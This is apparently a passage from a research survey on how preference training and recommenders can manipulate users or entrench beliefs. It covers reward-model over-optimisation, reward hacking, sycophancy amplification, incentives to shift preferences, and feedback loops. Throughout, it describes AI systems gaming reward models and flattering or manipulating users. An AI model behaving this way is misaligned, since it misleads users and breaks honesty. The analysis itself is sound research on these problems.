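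A system trained over a short horizon can't learn some kinds of influence. For example, if it takes 20 messages to talk someone out of a conviction, a system trained on five-message conversations can't learn how to do it.

A short horizon can also make influence less worthwhile. Under real-time reward, a horizon of one or two steps protects natural Bob because the system has no time to make up the reward it initially loses by influencing him. The paper's Theorem 1 generalises this to finite settings in which nothing is random, the person has two possible reward functions, and one particular action moves them permanently from the first to the second. Suppose the system can earn a higher long-run average real-time reward per step after influencing the person than it can without doing so, by some fixed margin. Then, for every sufficiently long horizon, every optimal policy influences the person,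 because the system loses a finite amount of reward once but gains the advantage at each later step.

The remaining effect works the other way, because a short horizon can exclude the harm that influence does later. In the paper's clickbait example, a recommender chooses between clickbait and ordinary news. Clickbait gets more reward at first, but it leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, which then get less. A recommender that considers only the next click always chooses clickbait, while one with a longer horizon mostly chooses news because it counts the later losses. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

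However, lengthening the horizon to get rid of clickbait could make it optimal to encourage addictive use, which takes longer to establish. Even for a single kind of influence, the incentive can appear and then disappear as the horizon grows. In one case that Carroll and colleagues construct, influence is impossible at a horizon of 1, possible but suboptimal from 2 to 5, optimal from 6 to 15, and suboptimal again from 16 onwards. They think influence is very unlikely to switch between optimal and suboptimal more often than this in practice, but this case shows that shorter horizons are not always safer.

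Shortening the horizon does little for someone whose starting preferences are the problem. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, one exposure scores 100 and one step without it scores −100, so the system shows him conspiracy theories even at a horizon of 1. Similarly, the chatbot gives Charlie an agreeable reply because he would rate it highly, whether or not his next message adds any reward. A short horizon removes the reward for planning to keep him as he is, but the replies may still keep him that way.

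It can also be hard to tell how long a system's horizon is. YouTube's recommender in 2016 chose one video at a time, by predicting how long the user would keep watching in that session. That prediction depends on the videos that come next. Carroll and colleagues show that such a system ends up with the same policy as one that plans over the whole session, if its predictions are accurate enough and the company repeatedly deploys it and retrains it on the results.

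### Freezing the target

Some researchers have proposed freezing a model of the user's preferences as a safeguard against manipulation, because a fixed score seems to remove the incentive to change them. If a developer grades the chatbot by what Charlie wanted last spring, changing what he wants today can't improve the grade.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) examines the proposal with causal diagrams. In such a diagram, a system can have an incentive to control something only if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to its reward. Freezing the score removes the direct arrow from the user's preferences to the reward. But a longer chain may remain, because preferences also affect what people do, which can affect the reward.

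A cooking game from Carroll and colleagues has a chain of this kind. A robot and a person make soup together, and the person can either put onions in the pot or carry finished dishes to the counter. They come to enjoy whichever job they do. At the start they care only about carrying dishes, but adding a single onion would make them like both jobs equally, and they would then carry fewer dishes. The robot's score stays fixed to the person's initial preferences, so it counts the dishes they carry but not the onions they add. The robot therefore has an incentive to stop them from ever adding an onion, even when adding one would help the team. It gains by preventing a new preference from forming, even though that preference isn't part of its score.

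With real-time reward, the robot would have the opposite incentive. Each dish takes three onions, so someone who loves handling onions has more chances to be pleased. The robot could earn more reward by blocking the plates until the person gave up and learned to like onions.

The developer can freeze the user's preferences more thoroughly by training the system as though they never changed, so that any real change affects neither the scoring nor the user's simulated behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a robot that must reach an ice cream before it melts. It earns a reward of 1 for taking the long path and 10 for the short one, but someone is standing on the short path, and the robot could push them into a river. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent pushes them. An agent trained as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does takes the long path, because pushing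 would gain it nothing.

Scoring a recommender as if preferences stayed at their starting values removes the incentive to change someone's preferences as a means to a higher score, but they can still change as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, assuming that users grow more interested in whatever they see. Scoring recommenders this way slowed the drift in preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift. Accurate recommendations made it faster because they showed people the same topics more often.

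Farquhar and colleagues conclude that freezing is safe only if the thing it protects is stable, meaning a system with no incentive to change it is unlikely to do harm by accident. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically and many influences pull them in different directions. They add that this would fail if the content a user found most interesting also happened to radicalise them. Similarly, the reply Charlie likes best also supports his belief, so a chatbot with no incentive to influence what he believes could still keep him believing it.

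Whether freezing removes the incentive to influence therefore depends partly on how that incentive is defined. Thorough freezing removes it under Farquhar and colleagues' definition, which requires that the system gain from controlling the person's preferences. It remains under the broader definition that Carroll and colleagues use, which counts any objective whose best policies all change how the person develops. Bob's lock-in shows why the broader definition matters. His score depends only on what the system shows him, so the system gains nothing from his being a conspiracy theorist, but its best policy still keeps him one.

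### When satisfying a preference changes it

The final step in the argument is that influence will keep people as they were. This step can fail more completely than the others, because satisfying someone's initial preferences sometimes requires changing those preferences.

Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In their version, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would find that he hated it. If the assistant's policies are scored by his initial preferences, the best one is to encourage him to become a poet and then to keep encouraging him for ever. But following this policy changes his preferences. Once he is a poet, he no longer has the preference that the assistant is satisfying, and he would score each step of his new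 life at −10.

A more everyday example has the same structure. A man wants to drink two units of water a day, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so he drinks one. An assistant can make him anxious about dehydration so that he aims for three. He then drinks two, as he first wanted, and the result gets a perfect score of 0 under the initial-reward objective. But he is now worried and disappointed with himself, and he scores the result at −5 by his new standards.

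These cases show that a fixed score doesn't always lock preferences in. Its effect depends on which outcomes the person originally rated highest, and on what state of mind goes with them. The initial-reward objective is still flawed, because Derek is miserable and the objective doesn't measure that. Since there is no limit to how unhappy the later version of a person could be, Carroll and colleagues conclude that an assistant can do arbitrarily badly by the person's current judgement while doing perfectly by their original one.

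Whether optimising a user's initial preferences entrenches their beliefs depends on what those preferences are. If a user initially rates frank corrections highly, even when they are unpleasant, an assistant that maximises those preferences will keep correcting her, and many of her beliefs may change while the preferences it maximises stay fixed. Charlie's initial ratings, by contrast, favour replies that agree with him, and hearing agreement every evening makes him less likely to question the belief behind those ratings.

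## How over-optimising a reward model amplifies agreement

Charlie would pick the agreeing answer only about 73% of the time, but training on his ratings can still produce a chatbot that agrees almost every time. This can happen because the reward model predicts his preferences inaccurately or because it predicts them accurately, and a developer would have to fix each problem differently.

### Measuring over-optimisation

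By 2022, researchers had often seen answers get worse when training pushed a learned score too far. Measuring the effect was expensive because people had to keep judging the new answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They treated its scores as the truth and called it the "gold" reward model.

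Gao and colleagues used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. From these labels they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, much as a developer would train one on human ratings. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell.

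They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model stays the same but writes $n$ answers, and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Both methods shift the answers away from what the starting model would usually give, and the KL divergence measures how far. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, and the starting model's gold score set to zero, the gold score $R$ closely followed

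$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, $a$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $b$ sets how fast the improvement wears off. The best-of-$n$ score peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and returns to zero at $d = a/b$. The reinforcement-learning score peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$.

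Suppose, with invented numbers, that $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$ for best-of-$n$. The peak is then at $d = 2$, a KL divergence of 4. This corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of about 24 million would be no better than taking the first answer.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then tested its predictions up to $n = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right very close to $d = 0$, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

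Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the fall in the gold score to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers might always have been better in that data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Random error in the proxy can't easily explain the fall. If the proxy were just the gold score plus well-behaved noise, choosing answers with high proxy scores would still raise the gold score, though by less than the proxy score.

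Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better results, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance. In these experiments, the KL penalty worked like stopping training early and didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues warn that the penalty's effect may depend on their settings.

### What later work has changed

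Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that these methods over-optimise too, and that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fits their results well when GPT-4's judgements are the gold standard. A quadratic in $d$ fits about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than its exact shape.

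The main advance since then concerns data. Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped but had no clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve. They prove that no method can improve average quality by more than

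$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread in quality, $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The $K$ term explains why quality first rises with the square root of the divergence. The $M$ term is a ceiling set by the data. Once $K$ passes roughly $\log(pM)$, extra pressure has nothing more to gain and risks over-optimisation.

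They tested the data term with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons ($M$). The best gold score grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which explained 97% to 99% of the variation with noise-free labels and slightly less with noisy ones. This growth is slow, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%. The gold standard was a model, and nobody has yet shown that the rule holds for human raters.

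### How pressure becomes agreement

These laws describe overall quality and don't show which kinds of answer become more common. Shapira and colleagues prove a theorem that does, for any trait of an answer. It starts from the exact solution given earlier, which multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Write $s = 1/\beta$ for the optimisation strength, so that a larger $s$ means more pressure towards a high score. Let $g$ be 1 for an answer that agrees with a false belief in the prompt and 0 for an answer that corrects it. Then

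$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_s}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\big(g,\ e^{s r}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{s r}\big]}.$$

The left-hand side is the change in how often the model agrees. The trained model's average of $g$ is $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g\,e^{sr}]/\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{sr}]$, and subtracting the starting model's average leaves the covariance in the numerator. So training increases agreement exactly when, among the answers the starting model gives, the agreeing ones tend to have larger values of $e^{sr}$.

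The formula becomes simpler when we split the answers into the two classes. Let $p$ now stand for the share of the starting model's answers that agree. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{sr}$ among agreeing answers and $m_0$ its average among corrections. The share that agree then changes by

$$p_s - p = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}.$$

Suppose 40% of the starting model's answers agree with a false belief, and the reward model scores agreement at 1 and correction at 0. Then $m_1 = e^s$ and $m_0 = 1$, so training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^s$. The table also includes a model that agrees only 1% of the time before training.

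| Optimisation strength $s$ | Agreement, starting from 40% | Agreement, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 52% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 64% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 83% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 99% | 60% |

Real scores vary among both agreeing answers and corrections, and strong optimisation pressure favours the highest-scoring answers. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and 1% score 3. If 40% of answers agree at the start, a pressure of strength 1 raises agreement to 60%, but a strength of 3 cuts it to 14%, because most answers are then corrections that score 3. A few extremely high-scoring flattering answers could have the opposite effect. The gap between the average scores of agreeing answers and corrections reliably predicts whether agreement will rise or fall only when the pressure is weak.

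### When the model knows the facts

The formula partly supports the view that a capable model will keep giving the correct answer. Its factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the model almost never agrees with the false belief, which Shapira and colleagues say effectively eliminates the amplification. In the table, an optimisation strength of 2 raises the confident model's rate of agreement only from 1% to 6.9%. If the model never agreed, its rate would stay at zero at any strength.

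But the protection weakens as optimisation gets stronger, because training multiplies the odds of agreement, however small they were. At a strength of 5, the model that agreed 1% of the time before training agrees 60% of the time afterwards. It is hard to say where real training falls on this scale, because the effect of a given strength depends on the size of the rewards.

$p$ is the share of answers that agree with the user after the user has stated a view, and a model that was confident beforehand can lose that confidence when someone disagrees. Sharma and colleagues tested this in 2023 by replying "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" to answers from five assistants. The assistants often abandoned correct answers, and the pattern was similar when they had reported more than 95% confidence.

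The theorem takes $p$ as given, so it doesn't explain where the starting model's agreement comes from. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that one early study found sycophancy in models that had only learned to continue text, but that a later check on OpenAI's models of that kind didn't reproduce the result. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, so its earlier training probably contributed.

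The objection is strongest for well-known facts. But Charlie's account alone is not enough to establish why his friend has gone quiet. A starting model might agree with him about half the time, and $p(1-p)$ is largest at that rate.

### Where the reward gap comes from

Agreement rises under weak optimisation pressure only if the reward model scores agreeing answers higher on average than corrections. Shapira and colleagues trace this gap to raters' comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction. Comparing two agreeing answers can't show whether a rater prefers agreement or correction.

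Take each such pair and turn the chance that raters choose the agreeing answer, $P$, into log-odds. A chance of 50% becomes 0 and a chance of 73% becomes 1. The measure of labeller bias is the average over all the pairs:

$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P}{1-P}\right].$$

If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters exactly, the average reward gap equals $B$, so the reward model scores agreement higher on average whenever $B$ is positive. If the formula is only an approximation, this is guaranteed only when $B$ exceeds a margin of error.

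$B$ can be negative even when raters choose agreement most of the time. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers each have a 60% chance of beating a correction, and the other 10% are embarrassingly wrong and have only a 1% chance. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons, but $B$ is about −0.09 because the heavy losses count for more than the narrow wins.

This bias favours whatever view the user has expressed, so $B$ can be positive for prompts on both sides of the same question. Balancing the training data between the two sides won't remove the bias. A reward model that learned it could therefore help entrench Charlie's belief.

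Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but haven't tested, that the bias is stronger when people rate answers to their own questions, because a rater who shares the misconception will tend to prefer the answer that repeats it. Thumbs-up buttons collect ratings of this kind, and so would a per-user reward model like Charlie's.

### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement over correction, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they had a language model write 64 agreeing replies and 64 corrections, then scored them with three public reward models trained on human comparisons. Agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The rate was similar for all three reward models, although the largest model was more than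 ten times the size of the smallest.

On most questions, then, these reward models scored the correction higher than the agreeing reply. The figure may partly reflect style, because the agreeing replies came from a model instructed to be supportive, and a reward model might reward their encouraging tone.

They then tested whether the gap predicts the effect of optimisation, using best-of-$n$ sampling with answers from a different language model. Picking from more answers made the chosen answer more sycophantic on questions where the reward model had favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. Some match was likely because the same reward model measured the gap and picked the answers, but the match also held for answers from another model.

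*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports how often some newer reward models switch from favouring the right answer to favouring a wrong one when the user suggests it. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, the rate ranged from 19.5% to 36.5% across four sets of questions. A version with 0.6 billion parameters switched more often on every set, so larger models within a family may be less prone to this. Another 8-billion-parameter model, from AllenAI, switched on 75.6% of school mathematics questions. An attempt to erase the tendency from that model's internal representations raised the figure to 88.7%.

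### Whether raters reward agreement or accuracy

Sharma and colleagues' analysis of preference data, described earlier, was the first substantial evidence that raters favour answers matching the user's views. But users are often right, and agreeing with them is then accurate. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated the cases where the user is right from the rest. They used HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset that Sharma and colleagues had used. They also used Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies to their own prompts, and Community Alignment, which contains choices by people in five countries.

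A language model judged how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user than the other answer did, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
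| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in every dataset. In HH-RLHF, much of the preference for agreement seems to come from cases where the user was right. This weakens the explanation that raters simply like flattery, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that a reward model could still learn from such data that agreement is good in general.

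Chatbot Arena is the exception. Its largest figure is for the kind of claim Charlie makes if he is wrong about his friend. Its voters rated answers to their own questions, which fits the conjecture about self-rating. But the datasets differ in many other ways, and HH-RLHF has the larger gap overall.

In personal conversations, raters may reward sympathy more than agreement about the facts. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. The preferred replies offered more emotional validation and used less direct language. Accepting the user's framing of the problem would matter most for Charlie's belief, but the preferred replies were not detectably more likely to do this.

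Raters can also choose agreement by mistake. Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts based on 266 common misconceptions and compared persuasive replies that agreed with the user to replies that corrected the user. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time.

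Crowd workers also generally preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't hold the misconceptions themselves and couldn't look anything up, so when they chose wrongly, the reply had probably fooled them.

Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects. Sharma and colleagues told a model to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 of its replies to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest. This made the replies more truthful overall, but about 75% of those to the hardest misconceptions were still sycophantic. If a perfect judge of truth had chosen from the same replies, about 25% would have been sycophantic. Some kinds of sycophancy also increased during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. The covariance theorem allows for mixed results, since the reward gap can favour agreement on some prompts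 and correction on others.

### Misreading people and reading them correctly

A reward model can favour agreement because it overrates how much people want it (misfit), or because people really do prefer agreeing answers and the model has learned this correctly (faithful fit). A developer could tell which is happening by showing the trained assistant's answers to the original raters. The problem is misfit if the raters like the answers less than the reward model's scores predict, and the fit is faithful if they like them as much as predicted, even when the answers are sycophantic.

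In the strict sense, over-optimisation results only from misfit, where the reward model fails to match the preferences it was trained to predict. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold model's preferences were correct by definition, so the gold score could fall only because the proxy model had predicted them wrongly. They acknowledge that labels can also fail to match what people intend, and say their experiment doesn't capture this problem.

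Writers often treat the two faults as one. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* lists sycophantic agreement, along with padded answers and invented reasoning, as a cause of the proxy score moving away from the true score. That is right if people don't want agreement, but if they do, agreement raises both the proxy score and the true score.

Some sycophancy does look like a reward model's failure to match people's preferences. Few people who ask for help with arithmetic want to hear that their wrong answer is right, yet the reward models in *One Bias After Another* often switched to favouring the wrong answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes work showing that flattery and padding exploit nearly the same region of a reward model's internal representations. A language model that had learned to use only one of them to raise its score also did more of the other,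 which suggests that some agreement comes from a general weakness in the score.

However, a reward model can produce sycophancy even when it accurately captures raters' preferences. In Shapira and colleagues' analysis of labeller bias, agreement rises even with unlimited data and a reward model that fits those preferences as well as possible. Bhattacharjee and colleagues produced a similar effect with written instructions. They had a language model write grading rubrics for 20 values, such as supportiveness, chosen as likely to encourage sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", so a judge that follows it correctly will reward agreement with users' errors.

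The researchers trained a small model against each rubric, and against an opposite rubric for comparison. After 1,000 steps, the models trained on the original rubrics agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposite ones. The gap widened during training, from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 1.7 at step 500 and 3.0 at step 1,000. This was a modest effect, given that the values were picked to produce it. Rubrics for 20 randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

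Replacing human raters with AI ones doesn't guarantee better labels. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's Gemma model used Claude's constitution, which discourages sycophancy, to compare answers. A reward model fitted to Gemma's choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight. The reward model may have fitted those choices well, in which case the problem was how Gemma applied the constitution.

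The usual remedies for over-optimisation address misfit in the reward model. A developer can collect more comparisons, use a larger reward model, stop training earlier or refit the reward model during training. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into $k$ rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, would add $b\,d\log k$ to the gold score if the constants stay the same from round to round.

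None of this helps when the reward model faithfully fits the raters' preferences, and more data could make the problem worse. By Aouad and colleagues' rule, a developer with more comparisons can optimise harder before quality suffers. If the raters prefer agreement, optimising harder produces more of it, and their approval rises too. The developer would have to change what the score rewards, for instance by subtracting a penalty for agreeing with false claims, which Shapira and colleagues derive from their theorem.

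Charlie's reward model fits his ratings accurately, so if the developer used those ratings as the gold standard, the score would not fall as the chatbot became more agreeable.

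## Preference drift and the loop between users and systems

A reward model describes Charlie as he was when he gave his ratings, however accurately it fits them. He may have changed on his own since then, because his friend wrote back or because he got tired of worrying. The chatbot may have changed him, in which case the drift is induced. Or the reward model may be stale, meaning that the developer still scores replies using Charlie's old ratings. People often call all three "preference drift", but a remedy for one can make another worse.

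People change their answers a good deal even when no system is influencing them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, just over 400 people chose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Some comparisons were repeated, and people switched their answers to these about 6% to 20% of the time, more often when the comparison was harder. For the people with the least stable answers, models fitted to their choices also became less accurate over time. Some of this is surely noise, since two weeks is a short time for people's moral views to change.

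A reward model can quickly become outdated. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) points out that a rating collected right after a reply can miss what the person learns later by acting on it. Charlie might give the top rating to a reply that tells him to confront his friend, then think less of it after the confrontation leads to an argument.

One remedy is to give older ratings exponentially less weight. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes work in which this weighting limited the total loss from drifting preferences, while a standard training method got worse. If each month's ratings count 10% less than the next month's, a year-old rating counts about 28% as much as a new one. Discounting old ratings makes sense if Charlie's preferences changed without the chatbot's influence. But if the chatbot changed them, his newest ratings are probably the ones it influenced most, and they get the most weight.

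### Recommenders that move their users

Researchers first worked much of this out for recommender systems, which choose the videos, articles or posts a person sees next. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models a user's interest in each item as a number that can change whenever the system shows the item. In the reinforcing case, ignoring the item lowers the number, while clicking on it raises the number and so makes another click more likely.

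Jiang and colleagues call this process degenerate if interests end up arbitrarily far from where they started. They prove that this can happen under mild conditions when a system shows the same item forever. Roughly, it is enough that interest above some level always has a chance of rising further, and interest below that level always has a chance of falling further.

They then simulated five recommenders, each showing a user five items out of 100 at every step. Interests degenerated fastest under a recommender that had data on which items would move the user most. The next fastest was one that had exact data on the user's current interests, followed by two that learned from clicks and finally one that chose at random. All but the random one soon narrowed to the same five items. Adding a little noise to the recommender with data on the user's current interests made the degeneration worse,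 because the noise led it to show items whose appeal grew faster. Constant exploration together with a steady supply of new items helped most.

The tendency to run to extremes is built into this simulation, so it shows which designs speed up the process but not whether real people behave this way. Even random recommendations pushed interests to extremes, though more slowly, so a user's starting point is a poor baseline.

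Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, asked when training will teach a system to change its users because doing so improves its score. A recommender scored on predicting clicks can improve by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. Training it only on immediate results should keep it from learning to do the second, since the gains from changing users come later.

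Krueger and colleagues tested this with a very small game. Cooperating loses the player half a point now and gains one point on the next turn, so a system trained only on the current turn's score should never cooperate. Ordinary training mostly gave that result. But when they trained many copies side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best, the systems often learned to cooperate. Each copy still learned only from its current score, but selection between copies favored those that scored more over many turns. A company that tries out several versions of an assistant and keeps the one with the most loyal users is also selecting in this way, so shortening the training horizon may do less than a developer expects.

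In a toy news recommender, the same kind of selection made predictions become accurate sooner and changed users' interests faster and further. Krueger and colleagues tried rotating the copies between environments so that no copy could benefit from changes it had made. This worked in the game but not in the news recommender.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed predicting how a recommender would affect people before releasing it. A developer would fit a model to records of what users saw and chose, then use it to simulate how their preferences would shift under a new recommender. The developer could then penalise the recommender for causing shifts that differ from those that seem safe.

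Their two baselines for safety were the user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would develop with random recommendations, a stand-in for how preferences evolve naturally. The table gives their simulated results, with the items users chose scored by a different set of preferences in each column.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Natural evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
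| Short horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short horizon, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender shifted users towards preferences that made their choices more predictable. They engaged more, but with items they would have disliked before. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30%. The penalty worked nearly as well when the recommender trained on simulated users whose behaviour had been inferred from past choices.

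The high scores in the bottom row are limited evidence that the penalty works, because training with the penalty meant optimising those same three scores. Carroll and colleagues also designed the simulated users so that manipulating them would be rewarded. They warn against using initial preferences as the only baseline, because the system would then act to keep people's preferences from changing. Krueger and colleagues similarly distinguish removing an incentive to change people's preferences from adding an incentive to preserve them. They argue that removing the incentive is often better, because people should be free to change their preferences in response to good arguments.

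### What happened on real platforms

Field experiments have had mixed results on whether recommenders change people's politics. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feed on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological one. They detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report an experiment from 2023 that randomly assigned 4,965 US users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed moved opinions about policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. Of those who were switched, 25% called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the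 chronological feed. Switching people from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect.

The asymmetry probably comes partly from the accounts people follow. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following those accounts after it was switched off. Switching the algorithm on or off did not significantly change party loyalty or affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own side and the other.

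*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) raises the same problem with the Meta experiments. Years of recommendations may have shaped whom a person follows, and a few weeks of a different feed won't undo that. The participants' friends were also still using the old feed, so participants continued to see posts influenced by it.

Changing what a feed promotes can affect polarisation. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rankings in a large field experiment, four of them designed to reduce polarisation, and found a significant effect on polarisation. This doesn't show that the ordinary ranking had caused the polarisation.

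The obvious test of entrenchment is to take the assistant away and see whether the user's beliefs change. The result from X matters for assistants because an assistant may have helped to form those beliefs even if they don't change.

### The lock-in hypothesis

With language models, the loop can run through everyone who shares an assistant. Qiu and colleagues argue that it can lead a whole population to settle on a false belief, because users and assistant double-count each other's opinions. In their model, this happens when the number of users times the two trust weights, $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$, exceeds 1. The reason is easiest to see by following a user's confidence, measured as the number of measurements it would take to justify it. Let $u_t$ be each user's confidence at step $t$. A round trip from the users to the assistant and back takes two steps, so

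$$u_{t+2} = (t+2) + (N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2\,u_t.$$

The first term is the user's own evidence, which grows by one measurement per step. The second is confidence that the user has received back from the assistant. The second term stays in proportion to the first if the multiplier is below 1, but grows exponentially and outweighs the user's evidence if the multiplier is above 1.

Suppose there are 100 users, and the users and the system each give the other's view a weight of 0.11, only about a ninth of the trust they give their own. The multiplier is then 1.21. After 100 steps, the users have taken 10,000 measurements in total, but each user is as confident as if they had personally taken about 750,000. The earliest measurements have gone round the loop most often, so they count for far more than later ones, and any errors in them become permanent.

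The theorem doesn't establish how large the final error will be. In this example it would typically be tiny, roughly a fiftieth of the error in a single measurement, because the independent mistakes of 100 people mostly cancel out. The loop is more dangerous if many users start with the same misconception, since they may become too confident to correct it by the time better evidence arrives.

Besides the simulation about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's legacy, Qiu and colleagues ran three others, on population decline, the quality of public discourse and the *Citizens United* ruling on political spending. GPT-4.1 Nano simulated both the 100 people, whose opinions came from a Reddit debating forum, and the authority that summarised their views. On every topic, opinions converged near one end of the scale.

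This result fits the hypothesis less well than it seems to. In the mathematical model, the group settles on a weighted average of what its members measured. The average opinion in the Ginsburg simulation began near the middle of the scale and finished around 0.9 out of 1, so something other than averaging must have raised it, perhaps the way the language model writes summaries. Language models that talk to each other may also converge anyway. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) found that the range of meanings in such conversations can narrow even while the vocabulary grows. Neither simulation included people who encountered new evidence from outside.

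### Signs of the loop in ChatGPT use

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models through a free website. Their version covered about 838,000 conversations from 167,000 users over a year. They arranged the concepts in these conversations into a tree, with broad subjects near the trunk and specific ideas at the tips. Their main measure of diversity is high if two randomly chosen concepts usually sit on distant branches. They focused on concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

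If the loop exists, the diversity of users' messages should fall over time, and the trend should turn downwards when a new model version, trained on newer human data, replaces the old one. Results for the first prediction were mixed. The diversity of value-laden concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5-turbo users. Qiu and colleagues suggest that some users were learning to use the models for more purposes.

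The data supported the second prediction better. On the main measure of diversity, the trend turned significantly downwards at all three version changes they could study, although for one of the three, most of the other measures showed no significant change. They also followed the most active 1% of users individually, controlling for time, language and other factors. In this analysis, all six measures indicated lower diversity after version changes, but only two of the results were significant.

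These measures track what people write about, not what they believe. Charlie could ask about fewer moral questions without becoming more certain of his answers. A new version may also be better at some tasks than others, which alone could change what people use it for. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why diversity drops.

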